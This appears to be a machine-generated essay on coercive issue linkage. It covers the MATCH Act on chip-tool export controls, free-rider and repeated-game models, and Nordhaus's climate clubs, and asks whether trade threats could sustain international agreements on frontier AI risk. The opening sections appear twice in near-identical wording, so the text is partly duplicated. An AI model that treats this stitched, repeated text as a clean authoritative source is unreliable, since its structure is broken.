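# Can coercive issue linkage sustain multilateral agreements on AI risk?

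## What is coercive issue linkage, and why is it proposed for AI?

Under a bill that the US Congress was negotiating in late 2026, allied countries that make chipmaking equipment would have 150 days to align their limits on sales to China with American ones. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would restrict that country's equipment makers itself. The trade minister of the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

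The bill, the MATCH Act, is an example of issue linkage, which means making behaviour on one issue depend on behaviour on another. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines it in nearly the same way and models it with two-player games. In coercive linkage, one state threatens to take away something another state already has unless it cooperates on the other issue. The state that makes the threat is the threatener, here the United States, and the states that face it are the targets, here mainly the Netherlands and Japan. Their companies could lose access to American technology. As ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, all the machines in question rely on some of it, and Washington could cut off, fine or seize the assets of a company that ignored its rules.

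It is only partly a case of coercive issue linkage, because the demand and the penalty both concern chip tools. If an ally refuses, the United States still gets part of what it wanted by imposing the controls itself. Putting a tariff on a country's cars because it will not cut its carbon emissions would be a clearer case, and much of the theory comes from climate policy.

*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018) follows Giovanni Maggi's classification of linkage into three types by purpose. Participation linkage threatens sanctions on one issue to get countries to join an agreement on another. Enforcement linkage punishes a broken promise in one area with penalties in another. Negotiation linkage lets countries bargain over several issues at once and trade a concession on one for a gain on another, and it need not involve any threat. The MATCH Act would use the first two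 types. Its deadline would push allies to adopt the controls, and American restrictions would return if an ally later weakened them.

### Threats and rewards

Under reward linkage, a country gains something new if it cooperates on the other issue. Reward and coercive linkage can look interchangeable. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2009) starts from the observation that threatening to take $100 from those who do not comply should change behaviour as much as promising $100 to those who do. The European Union uses both kinds of linkage on the same developing countries. It can withdraw tariff preferences from a country that violates conventions on forced labour, and it gives extra preferences to vulnerable countries that ratify and carry out a list of agreements on human rights, labour and the environment.

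The sender has to pay for a promised reward if the target agrees, but has to carry out a threat only if the target refuses. A threat that works perfectly therefore costs the sender nothing. But sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them too, so the target may doubt that the sender will follow through.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, compare two kinds of trade agreement. Members of a preferential trade agreement lower tariffs among themselves. Members of what they call a coercive trade agreement supply a public good and raise tariffs on countries that do not. They argue that a country has much less to gain from a further tariff cut than it has to lose from an increase, because tariffs are already low.

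The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with non-members and provided payments to help poor countries comply. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the payments helped make the trade threat fair, since some countries that damage a shared resource have little interest of their own in protecting it. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also leaves some room for rewards, as it requires officials to brief Congress on incentives that might persuade allies to cooperate.

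### The free-rider problem

Linkage is meant to solve a problem with global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them. A stable climate is the usual example, and a lower risk of a pandemic is another. Each country wants these goods to exist but would like the others to provide them.

Barrett and Dannenberg put numbers on this. Each country either contributes or does not. A country that does not contribute keeps 5 units for itself. Each contribution is worth 2 units to every country, including the one that made it. With five countries, the payoffs to any one of them are:

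| Other countries that contribute | Payoff if this country does not contribute | Payoff if it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |

Whatever the others do, a country is 3 units better off not contributing. So nobody contributes and each ends with 5, although each could have had 10 if all had contributed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the choice that is best for each player leaves all of them worse off. If α is what a country keeps by not contributing, β is what one contribution gives to each country, and N is the number of countries, the dilemma exists when βN > α > β. If β were larger than α, a country would contribute even if no others did, and no treaty would be needed.

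A voluntary treaty improves on this only a little. Suppose members decide together and contribute only if each would get more than 5. Two members would get 4 each, so they would not contribute. Three would get 6 each, and none gains by leaving, since the remaining two would stop contributing and the leaver would fall back to 5. But a fourth member gets 8 inside and 11 outside, so it leaves. With these payoffs, the treaty settles at three members however many countries there are. In the example, the two outsiders get 11 each, while the members, who make all the contributions, get 6 each.

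A court could hold all five to a contract if they were in the same country, but Barrett stresses that no third party can do this effectively between countries. Joining is voluntary, and an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it worthwhile to keep it and to punish those who break it.

### Why trade agreements are easier to enforce

Trade has its own prisoner's dilemma. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a country does best when it alone imposes a tariff. Free trade is next best, followed by tariffs in both directions, and a country does worst when only its partner imposes a tariff. So each government is tempted to impose one, though both are better off if neither does.

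Trade differs because it happens between pairs of countries. Five countries make ten pairs, and each pair plays a separate two-player game. If one country breaks its promise, its partner can respond with a tariff. This hurts the first country and immediately improves its partner's position, without affecting the other countries' trade. Barrett and Dannenberg call this direct reciprocity.

Nothing like it is available for the public good. Within that issue, countries can punish a free rider only by withholding their own contributions, which also hurts the members still contributing. Suppose all five countries contribute, and then one stops and gets 13. If another stops in reply, the free rider still gets 11, more than the 10 it got when it cooperated. Two others have to stop before its payoff drops to 9, and the two countries still contributing then get 4 each, less than if nobody had cooperated.

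This is why some propose using trade to punish free riders. Conconi describes the logic as linking a good that suffers from free riding to one whose benefits countries can withhold from outsiders. For example, countries can shut a free rider out of their markets but not out of a stable climate.

Trade cooperation is itself fragile, though, as Armstrong (2023) describes in *International Economic Policy for Asia*. The World Trade Organization has been unable to enforce its rulings on all members since 2019, because the United States vetoed the appointment of appeal judges, and both Washington and Beijing have used trade for political ends. If a linked threat fails, cooperation on both trade and AI may suffer.

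### Joining, complying, defecting, hedging

Whether a threat worked can be judged by participation, which is joining an agreement, or by compliance, which is doing what an agreement or a threatener requires. Most governments keep the treaties they sign, and Barrett offers two possible explanations. Custom and the fear of a bad reputation may hold them to their word, or they may sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway. In the second case, even perfect compliance is no evidence of cooperation. Full participation can also mislead, because a treaty may attract every country by requiring very little of each.

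Defection is breaking or leaving an agreement, openly or in secret. Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took effect in 2012, was open and lawful. Barrett argues that the main problem is keeping countries from leaving, because a state has to comply only with treaties it belongs to and can usually withdraw after giving notice. A country can gain no more by cheating than by acting as an outsider, so a punishment large enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. I would add that this holds only if the other members can see the cheating. A country that defects in secret gets the benefits of both membership and free riding without being punished.

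## What is coercive issue linkage, and why is it proposed for AI?

A bill that the US Congress was negotiating in late 2026 would give allied countries that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to align their limits on sales to China with American ones. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would put its own restrictions on that country's equipment makers. The trade minister of the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

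The bill, the MATCH Act, is an example of issue linkage, which means making behaviour on one issue depend on behaviour on another. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined it in nearly the same way and distinguished linkage under coercion or threat from mutual linkage, which gives both sides an outcome they prefer to the one they would otherwise get. In coercive linkage, a country loses something it already has unless it cooperates on the other issue. Here the threatener is the United States, and the targets are mainly the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies could lose access to American technology. As ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, all the machines in question rely on some of that technology, and Washington could cut off or fine a company that ignored its rules.

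This is not a pure case of coercive issue linkage, because the demand and the penalty both concern chip tools, and if an ally refuses, the United States gets part of what it wanted anyway by imposing the controls itself. A purer case would be a tariff imposed on a country's cars because it will not cut its carbon emissions, and much of the theory comes from climate policy.

*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) uses Giovanni Maggi's classification of linkage by purpose. Participation linkage uses the threat of sanctions on one issue to get countries to join an agreement on another. Enforcement linkage penalizes a country in one area for breaking a promise in another. Negotiation linkage, which need not involve a threat, means bargaining over several issues at once so that a country can trade a concession on one for a gain on another. The MATCH Act has elements of participation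 linkage, because its deadline pushes allies to adopt the controls, and of enforcement linkage, because American restrictions would return if an ally later weakened them.

### Threats and rewards

In reward linkage, a country gains something new if it cooperates on the other issue. Threats and rewards can look interchangeable. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2009) starts from the observation that if promising $100 to those who comply changes behaviour, threatening to take $100 from those who do not should change it just as much. The European Union uses both threats and rewards with developing countries. It can withdraw tariff preferences from a country that violates conventions on forced labour, and it gives extra preferences to vulnerable countries that ratify and carry out a list of agreements on human rights, labour and the environment.

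A sender has to pay for a reward when the target agrees, but has to carry out a threat only when the target refuses. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that nobody has to carry out a trade sanction if the threat of it works. This makes threats look easy to use, but a sanction may also hurt the country that imposes it, so the target may doubt that the threat is real.

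In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) compare two kinds of trade agreement. Members of a preferential trade agreement lower tariffs among themselves. Members of what they call a coercive trade agreement supply a public good and raise tariffs on countries that do not. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that, because tariffs are already low, a country probably has much less to gain from a further cut than it has to lose from an increase.

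The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned members from trading those chemicals with non-members and provided payments to help poor countries comply. Barrett argues that the payments helped make the threat of a trade ban fair, since some countries that damage a shared resource have no interest of their own in protecting it. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also leaves some room for rewards, as it requires officials to brief Congress on incentives that might persuade allies to cooperate.

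### The free-rider problem

Governments consider linkage because some forms of cooperation are very hard to sustain on their own, above all the supply of global public goods. These are benefits, such as a stable climate, that every country enjoys whether or not it contributes. Each country wants the good to exist but would like the others to provide it.

Barrett and Dannenberg put numbers on this. Each country either contributes or does not. A country that does not contribute keeps 5 units for itself. Each contribution is worth 2 units to every country, including the one that made it. With five countries, the payoffs to any one of them are:

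| Other countries that contribute | Payoff if this country does not contribute | Payoff if it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |

Whatever the others do, a country is 3 units better off not contributing. So no country contributes, and each ends with 5 when it could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Let α be what a country keeps by not contributing, β what one contribution gives to each country, and N the number of countries. The dilemma exists when βN > α > β. If β were larger than α, a country would contribute even if no other country did, and no treaty would be necessary.

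A voluntary treaty improves on this only a little. Suppose members decide together and contribute only if that leaves each of them with more than 5. Two members would get 4 each, so they would not contribute. Three would get 6 each, and none would gain by leaving, because the remaining two would stop contributing and the leaver would fall back to 5. A fourth member would get 8 by staying and 11 by leaving, so it would leave. With these payoffs, the treaty settles at three members however many countries there are. In the example, the two outsiders get 11 each, while the three members who make all the contributions get 6 each.

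A court could hold all five to a contract within a country, but Barrett stresses that no third party can do this effectively between countries. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members must find it worthwhile to keep it and to punish those who break it.

### Why trade agreements are easier to enforce

Trade has its own prisoner's dilemma. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a country does best when it imposes a tariff and its partner does not. Free trade is second best, mutual tariffs are third, and facing a tariff without imposing one is worst. So each country is tempted to impose a tariff, though both are better off if neither does than if both do.

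Trade, by contrast, happens between pairs of countries. Five countries make ten pairs, and each pair plays a separate two-player game. If one country breaks its promise, its partner can respond with a tariff of its own, which hurts the cheater, immediately improves the partner's position, and does not affect trade between other pairs. This is called direct reciprocity.

Nothing like it is available for the public good. Suppose all five countries contribute, and then one stops and collects 13. If another stops in reply, the free rider still gets 11, more than the 10 it got by cooperating. Its payoff drops to 9 only if two others stop, and the two countries still contributing then get 4 each, less than if nobody had ever cooperated. The only punishment available within the issue therefore also hurts the countries that kept contributing.

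Some proposals therefore use trade penalties to enforce agreements on other issues. Conconi describes the logic as linking a good that suffers from free riding to one whose benefits are largely excludable. A country's trading partners can exclude it from their markets, even though they can't exclude it from the benefits of a stable climate.

However, *International Economic Policy for Asia* (Armstrong, 2023) describes a trading system already under strain. The World Trade Organization has been unable to enforce its rules for all members since 2019, because the United States vetoed the appointment of appeal judges, and the United States and China have both used trade for political ends. A linked threat therefore relies on fragile trade cooperation, and if the threat fails, trade may suffer along with the cause it was supposed to help.

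### Joining, complying, defecting, hedging

Whether a threat worked depends on whether one measures participation, which means joining an agreement, or compliance, which means doing what an agreement or a threatener requires. Most governments comply with the treaties they sign, and Barrett gives two possible explanations. Custom and the fear of a bad reputation may hold them to their word, or they may sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway. In the second case, even perfect compliance is no evidence of cooperation. Full participation can also mislead, because a treaty may attract every country by asking very little of each.

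Defection is breaking or leaving an agreement, openly or in secret. Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, was open and lawful, and took effect in 2012. Barrett argues that leaving is harder to prevent than cheating, because a state has to comply only with treaties it belongs to and can withdraw after giving notice. A country that cheats can gain at most what it would gain by acting as an outsider, so a credible punishment large enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. This reasoning holds only if the other members can see the cheating. A country that defects in secret gets the benefits of both membership and free riding without being punished.

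Hedging is complying for now while reducing dependence on the threatener or keeping the forbidden option within reach. An ally that adopted the American rules while paying its toolmakers to replace American parts would be hedging, and the threat would look successful in that year's records. The ally would be improving its outside option, meaning what a target can still get if it refuses and the threatener follows through. Armstrong makes a related point about trade in general, that an open multilateral system weakens coercion because it greatly reduces how much the target loses.

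Compliance under a threat is therefore different from lasting compliance. Complying under a threat shows only that the penalty outweighed the gain from refusing at that moment. Compliance lasts if the threat stays in place and credible, or if the target keeps complying after the threat ends or the threatener's leverage falls. The target may do so because its interests have changed, for instance because its companies have found other customers. The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the MATCH Act would expire after five years. If an ally still matched American controls in year four, that would not show whether it would continue in year six.

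### Frontier AI and two kinds of agreement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train and run them on very large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power is called compute. The Vandenberg Coalition's *Primer* (2026), a brief in favour of the MATCH Act, describes compute as critical to both developing and using advanced AI. Compute controls restrict the chips, the machines that make them, and access to them. Most of the risks that governments have said they want to limit together cross borders. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in naming the risks of misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and of losing control over systems that do not act as people intend.

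If an AI system from one country helped someone make a pathogen, the damage would spread beyond that country. A government that makes its developers slow down or test for such dangers protects everyone, but it alone loses revenue and perhaps military advantage. To that extent AI safety has the structure of the table above, though the numbers could be quite different. A government that expects an uncontrolled system to harm its own people first has a strong reason for care whatever others do. Its β is high, and there may be no dilemma. But the temptation to defect may also grow as others cooperate, unlike in the table. If every rival holds back, the one country that presses on could gain a lead worth far more than it would be in a crowded race.

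Linkage is appealing for AI because a few countries already control the supply of advanced chips and tools, which are inputs to the AI development that worries them. These countries can withhold supply, and they might do so for two quite different purposes.

One is a denial coalition, a group of states that keeps chips or tools from a rival. The MATCH Act is an example. The U.S. House of Representatives draft justifies it by citing AI's effect on "military affairs and the balance of power" and the advantage that the United States and its allies hold. It does not offer China relief in return for safer AI. The free riders are other suppliers. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), which promotes the bill, objects that allied companies fill the gap when American toolmakers face stricter rules, and presents the bill's deadline as leverage in negotiations with those allies.

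A mutual-restraint agreement, by contrast, limits every member's own AI development, and both the rival and the government making the threat have to be members. A government that demanded limits on another country's frontier AI but accepted none itself would be pursuing denial instead.

Stan notes that the Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023, introduced its own controls on ASML's advanced machines that same year, and has tightened them several times since. This is fairly good evidence that an ally dependent on American technology will give up some sales to a third country under pressure, but it is a poor guide to whether the United States or China would hold back its own best AI systems because of a trade threat. Both are large enough to retaliate with their own tariffs, and both would be giving up far more than export revenue. A breach inside a data centre would also be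 harder to detect than a machine crossing a border.

Denying a country advanced chips may also remove the leverage needed to secure its restraint. A threat puts at risk something the target already has, and a country that cannot buy the chips has no supply to lose. Offering to restore the supply would be a reward, with the drawbacks of a reward, and the offer would lose value each year as the country learned to make its own chips.

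## How can a threat over trade make a separate promise hold?

Maggi's three kinds of linkage use trade at different stages of an agreement. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022) explains that economists tend to study negotiation linkage with bargaining games, participation linkage with games about forming coalitions, and enforcement linkage with repeated games.

Linkage in negotiation can work without any threat. Suppose that under one agreement country A would gain 6 and country B would lose 2, while under another B would gain 6 and A would lose 2. Each country would refuse the agreement that hurts it, but a package of the two leaves both 4 better off. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, trace this idea back at least to a 1979 paper by Tollison and Willett. Packages take longer to negotiate, though, and the order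 of the talks can matter. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which a country that exports polluting goods wants a binding promise of free trade before talks on pollution begin, because free trade commits it to polluting more and so strengthens its bargaining position.

Whether participation linkage works depends partly on how many other countries have already joined. Enforcement linkage applies once countries have made their promises, and the World Trade Organization permits a limited form of it. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) gives the example of Ecuador, which won authorization to ignore its intellectual-property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for the EU's trade policy on bananas.

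### When a promise holds

Agreements between countries have to be self-enforcing, so a promise holds only if a country would not gain overall by breaking it. Economists work out when this is true using a repeated game, in which the same countries face the same choice again and again. A government that cheats gains once, while its partners are still cooperating. They stop cooperating from the next period on, so it loses the value of their cooperation in every later period.

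Later losses count for less than immediate ones. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next period compared with this one. A loss of L in every future period then counts as dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d) times L. If G is the one-time gain from cheating, the promise holds when

G ≤ d/(1 − d) × L

Limão uses this condition, and his d also reflects the chance that the relationship will continue. A government may therefore have a low d because it is impatient or because it expects the relationship to collapse anyway. Harstad's *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (2024) adds the chance of detection to the condition.

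For example, a country might make one promise on trade and another on security. By cheating on trade, it would gain 2 once and lose 4 in every later period. By cheating on security, it would gain 5 once and lose 3 in every later period. If its partners link the two promises, a breach of either one ends cooperation on both. A country that breaks one promise then has no reason to keep the other, since it will lose both benefits anyway. It breaks both together, gains 7 once, and loses 7 in every later period.

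The table gives the weighted loss, which is d/(1 − d) times the loss per period, for several values of d.

| d | Trade alone (gain 2) | Security alone (gain 5) | Linked (gain 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 7.4, holds | 5.6, holds | 13.0, holds |
| 0.6 | 6.0, holds | 4.5, fails | 10.5, holds |
| 0.5 | 4.0, holds | 3.0, fails | 7.0, only just holds |
| 0.45 | 3.3, holds | 2.5, fails | 5.7, fails |

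At d = 0.6, the threat of losing trade cooperation is worth 6, but a threat worth 2 would be enough to sustain the trade promise. The remaining 4 is spare enforcement power, the part of a possible punishment on one issue that is not needed to sustain cooperation on that issue. The threat behind the security promise is 0.5 too small, and linkage lets the spare power from trade cover that gap.

At d = 0.5, trade has 2 to spare, which is exactly what security needs. At d = 0.45, trade has only 1.3 to spare and security needs 2.5, so the country breaks both promises, although it would have kept the trade promise if security had not been tied to it. With these numbers, linkage helps only when d is at least 0.5 and below 0.625. At 0.625 or higher, the security promise holds without linkage. Between one third and 0.5, linkage ends trade cooperation that would otherwise have survived.

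If the payoffs simply add up, a country that would break each of two promises separately would also break them together. Linkage can therefore help only if one promise has more punishment behind it than it needs. Linkage also does not help if the two issues are alike. If cheating on security also gained a country 2 and lost it 4, linkage would double both the temptation and the punishment, and the promises would hold from d = 1/3 with or without it. Conconi credits this result to Bernheim and Whinston, who studied firms that collude in several markets. According to Vaaßen, Maggi finds that none of his three kinds of linkage helps unless the issues differ or affect each other.

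### All-or-nothing deals

Trade cooperation collapses at d = 0.45 only because the deal is all or nothing. In Limão's model, governments choose how much to cooperate on each issue, and he proves that linked punishments can sustain any level of cooperation that separate punishments can. Suppose that halving the security promise halves both the gain from breaking it and the loss when it ends. At d = 0.45, the gain from cheating on the linked deal and the weighted loss are then both 4.5, so the weaker deal just holds. But the threatener has to judge the target's d correctly to find that deal. If it overestimates the target's patience, it will demand too much and lose trade cooperation as well.

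Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, distinguish linkage, which lets countries cooperate on several issues, from a tie-in, which requires them to agree on all the issues or none. They model countries that trade with each other and pollute across borders, and ask which agreements these countries would join, assuming that signed agreements are binding. A tie-in is more likely to help when pollution policy matters little compared with trade and outsiders could otherwise free-ride on a partial environmental agreement. It can do harm when cutting pollution is expensive and free-riding is difficult, because a single country may then prefer to stay out of every agreement. By the same reasoning, a rule that closed markets to any country without limits on its AI would be risky if governments thought advanced AI was worth more than the trade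 at stake.

Long and colleagues add uncertainty with a model in which two countries sign agreements on two issues, and each then learns privately whether each agreement has turned out well or badly for it. If the agreements are separate, a country can leave a bad one and keep a good one, but if they are joined, it has to keep both or leave both. Long and colleagues give Brexit as an example, since Britain would arguably have liked to keep free trade in goods while dropping free movement of workers.

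The effect of linkage depends on how bad the bad outcomes are. Suppose each agreement is worth 4 to a country if it turns out well and −1 if it turns out badly, with even odds, and nothing if either country leaves. Two separate agreements are then worth 2 to each country on average, and a joint one is worth 2.25, because a country with one good result and one bad result stays in. If a bad result is worth −3 instead, the joint agreement is worth only 0.75. Countries with mixed results still stay in, but they now lose more from the bad agreement than their partners gain from it. The version published in 2023, *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements*, concludes that separate agreements do better whenever uncertainty is large enough. Vaaßen extends the model to shocks that hit both countries at once and finds that they make linkage less likely still.

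This is a serious objection to linking trade with AI, because governments know little about what advanced AI will be worth to them in a few years. A limit that seems a small sacrifice when they sign could later seem a very large one, and in a joint agreement a country that wanted to drop the limit would have to give up the trade terms too.

### Moving enforcement power and creating it

In the numerical example, trade cooperation stays intact while it supports the security promise, because the threat of trade punishment is stronger than trade cooperation alone requires. If governments already cooperate on trade as much as their punishments allow, a stronger security promise will require them to give up some trade cooperation.

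Limão calls this a reallocation of enforcement, and shows that it happens when the two policies are independent, as with tariffs on cars and rules on whaling. Linkage then strengthens cooperation on the issue that is harder to enforce and weakens it on the other. Suppose two countries have free trade and a weak environmental agreement. If they let tariffs rise slightly above zero, trade suffers very little, but neither country can gain as much by cheating on tariffs. This frees enforcement power, which they can use to demand more of each other on the environment, but consumers of imported goods pay higher prices. Opponents of linkage at the WTO fear this kind of trade-off, and Limão thinks his result gives their fear a formal basis. He also cites a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason, in which cooperation rose in one market and fell in the other when the same players met in both.

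Linkage can also create enforcement power if the issues affect each other. Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linkage only moves spare enforcement power between issues when they are separable, increases the total when they are substitutes, and reduces it when they are complements. Issues are substitutes if a gain on one is worth less to a government that already has a gain on the other. Cheating on both issues might then bring 6 instead of 7, and the loss from ending cooperation on both might be 8 instead of 7. The linked deal would hold even at d = 0.45, because the weighted loss of 6.5 exceeds the gain of 6. Spagnolo's *On Interdependent Supergames* also shows that firms that meet in several markets may be able to collude in all of them even when they could not collude in any one alone.

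If the issues are complements, the gain from cheating on both might be 8 and the loss 6, so the deal that held before at d = 0.5 would fail. Spagnolo suggests that governments in this position may do better by assigning the issues to separate, independent agencies.

Limão finds that linkage creates enforcement power when policies are complements. This only seems to contradict Spagnolo, who applies the word to payoffs rather than policies. Both describe cases in which cheating on everything at once brings less than the separate gains added together. In Limão's model, a cheater raises its tariff on cars and cuts its tax on the pollution from making them. The tariff leads domestic factories to make more cars and pollute more, which makes the pollution tax more useful to the country itself, so the country gains less from cutting it. Limão finds that the combined gain is smaller only if the pollution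 crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and companies that compete with imports are not too powerful politically.

Currarini and Marchiori (2022) reach a similar result in *Issue linkage* by studying how coalitions form. When the issues are independent, linkage lowers total welfare unless countries can exclude outsiders almost completely from the benefits of the less critical issue. When the issues are complements, linkage can increase both cooperation and welfare.

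A country that breaks a promise to limit its AI systems gains less if it cannot buy the chips to run them. A tariff on its steel would cost it money but would not reduce what it gains from breaking the promise. This is a reason to expect a threat over chips to work better than one over ordinary trade, as long as the country cannot get chips elsewhere.

### Has the threatener already used its leverage?

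The threatener may not be free to use the target's dependence on trade, though the discussion so far has assumed it is. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used bargaining theory to argue that a country does not gain political influence over another simply because the other depends on it more. It gains influence only if trading economic resources for political concessions leaves both countries better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone.

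Suppose trade between A and B produces 10 a year, and A has bargained its way to 7 of that because B needs the trade more. A now demands a security promise that would leave B worse off by 2. A has already gained all it can by threatening to walk away, so B will want better terms of trade in return. If A values the promise at 5, it can give up 3 of its trade gains, which leaves A with 9 and B with 4, and both are better off. If A values the promise at 1, no exchange can satisfy both of them. On this view, A has to compensate B for the promise, and B's dependence on the trade does not reduce the compensation B needs.

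The objection is strongest when two governments bargain directly over their economic relationship and use all their leverage, which is rare in trade. Companies and their customers set most prices, and governments that sign trade agreements promise not to pressure each other with tariffs, so some leverage goes unused. Dependence may also have grown since the governments last bargained. A country that negotiated its trade terms before AI chips mattered never had to make concessions for access to the chips it now relies on.

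A threatener can also pressure companies that took no part in the bargaining. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model a dominant country that uses economic threats against foreign firms as well as governments. The MATCH Act would work partly this way.

These replies work only while some leverage is left. A government that has already used a tariff threat to win better trade terms cannot use it again to win limits on AI unless it gives back some of what it won or threatens a larger penalty.

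### Would the threatener act, and then stop?

A might threaten to end all trade if B refuses the security promise. But A would lose 7 a year by ending trade, so B can reasonably doubt that A would do it for a promise worth 5. A threat influences its target only if the target believes the other side would rather carry it out than tolerate a breach.

The threatener's choice also depends on d. Suppose punishing a breach lowers the threatener's payoff by 3 in total and restores compliance that is worth 2 to it in every later period. At d = 0.6, those later benefits are worth 3 today, just enough to justify the penalty. At d = 0.5, they are worth only 2, and the threatener does better not to punish. It may still punish if it has similar agreements with other countries and wants to deter them from breaching too.

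In a repeated game, permanent punishment is the most powerful threat, but it is hard to believe because, after a breach, both sides would be better off forgetting about it and starting again. A target that expects this has less to fear. Limão acknowledges the problem but thinks that allowing for it would reduce how much cooperation governments can sustain without changing the comparison between linked and separate enforcement.

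A shorter punishment can be enough. At d = 0.6, the linked deal from the table holds if the partners stop cooperating for three periods and then resume, because the lost cooperation is worth 8.2, more than the gain of 7 from breaking the deal. Two periods of lost cooperation would be worth only 6.7, so the threatener has to keep up the penalty for all three, even though both sides lose by it.

The target also has to believe that the penalty will end once it complies, since it has a reason to comply only if the threatener will then treat it better. Suppose, again at d = 0.6, that the target expects to lose its trade benefits in three periods out of four whatever it does. If it breaks both promises, it then loses only 4 a period instead of 7. Those losses count for 6 in total, less than the gain of 7, so the target breaks both promises. A harsher penalty would not help much if the target expected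 to suffer it anyway.

A government may keep a penalty in place even after the target complies, because industries that profit from a tariff will lobby to keep it, or because a government that has won one concession may be tempted to ask for another. *Coercive Trade Policy* (Anesi and Facchini, 2019) finds a related problem in disputes over trade practices. A government that acts alone may demand so much that the target refuses, because it is also using the demand as a signal. Committing to the dispute procedure of an international organization caps the demand, which makes compliance more likely even if the organization cannot enforce its rulings. A similar commitment might reassure a target that penalties will end, for example if a third party decided whether the target had complied.

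This would be especially hard to arrange for AI chips. A government that restricts chips to protect its military lead has a reason to keep restricting them even if the target accepts every safety limit it proposes. If the target thinks that is the real motive, it has little reason to accept the limits.

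## When does a coalition that threatens outsiders draw them in?

The threat of losing trade can hold a country to an agreement it has joined, but a country that hasn't joined has broken no rule. If only a few others have joined, losing access to their markets may do it little harm. Its choice therefore depends on how many others it expects to join, and their choices depend on similar expectations.

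Barrett (1997) found in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* that a credible threat of trade sanctions may bring every country into an agreement to supply a global public good, provided that the treaty has a minimum participation clause. The clause means that the treaty binds nobody until a stated number of states has joined, so no government risks ending up in a small and costly coalition. In his model, members then never have to restrict trade. The Montreal Protocol has both a minimum participation clause and a trade ban.

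### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), describes the best-known proposal of this type. Club members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, with carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton and tariffs from 0 to 10%. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 or 3% produced full or nearly full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5% secured more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

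His calculation for the United States assumes a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 4%, and that the other rich countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States $11.6 billion a year in extra emissions cuts and save it $3.4 billion in climate damage, so without a tariff it would do better to stay out. With the tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade as an outsider. As a member, it would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside, because a large importer can make foreign sellers lower their prices. Joining would therefore leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

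The club fails at a target carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the price, while the cost of the trade penalty stays the same. Most regions then prefer to pay the tariff, which leaves few members to impose it. At medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target.

All of this assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would obey such a ban, since a country normally refrains from imposing tariffs only because it expects others to do the same. Most of the American gain from joining comes from tariffs that meet no retaliation. If those tariffs brought in nothing, the gain would fall from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion, before counting any damage from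 retaliation.

Nordhaus presented the club as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal, and warned that it could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate. Barrett (2008) similarly cautioned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### A club whose outsiders fight back

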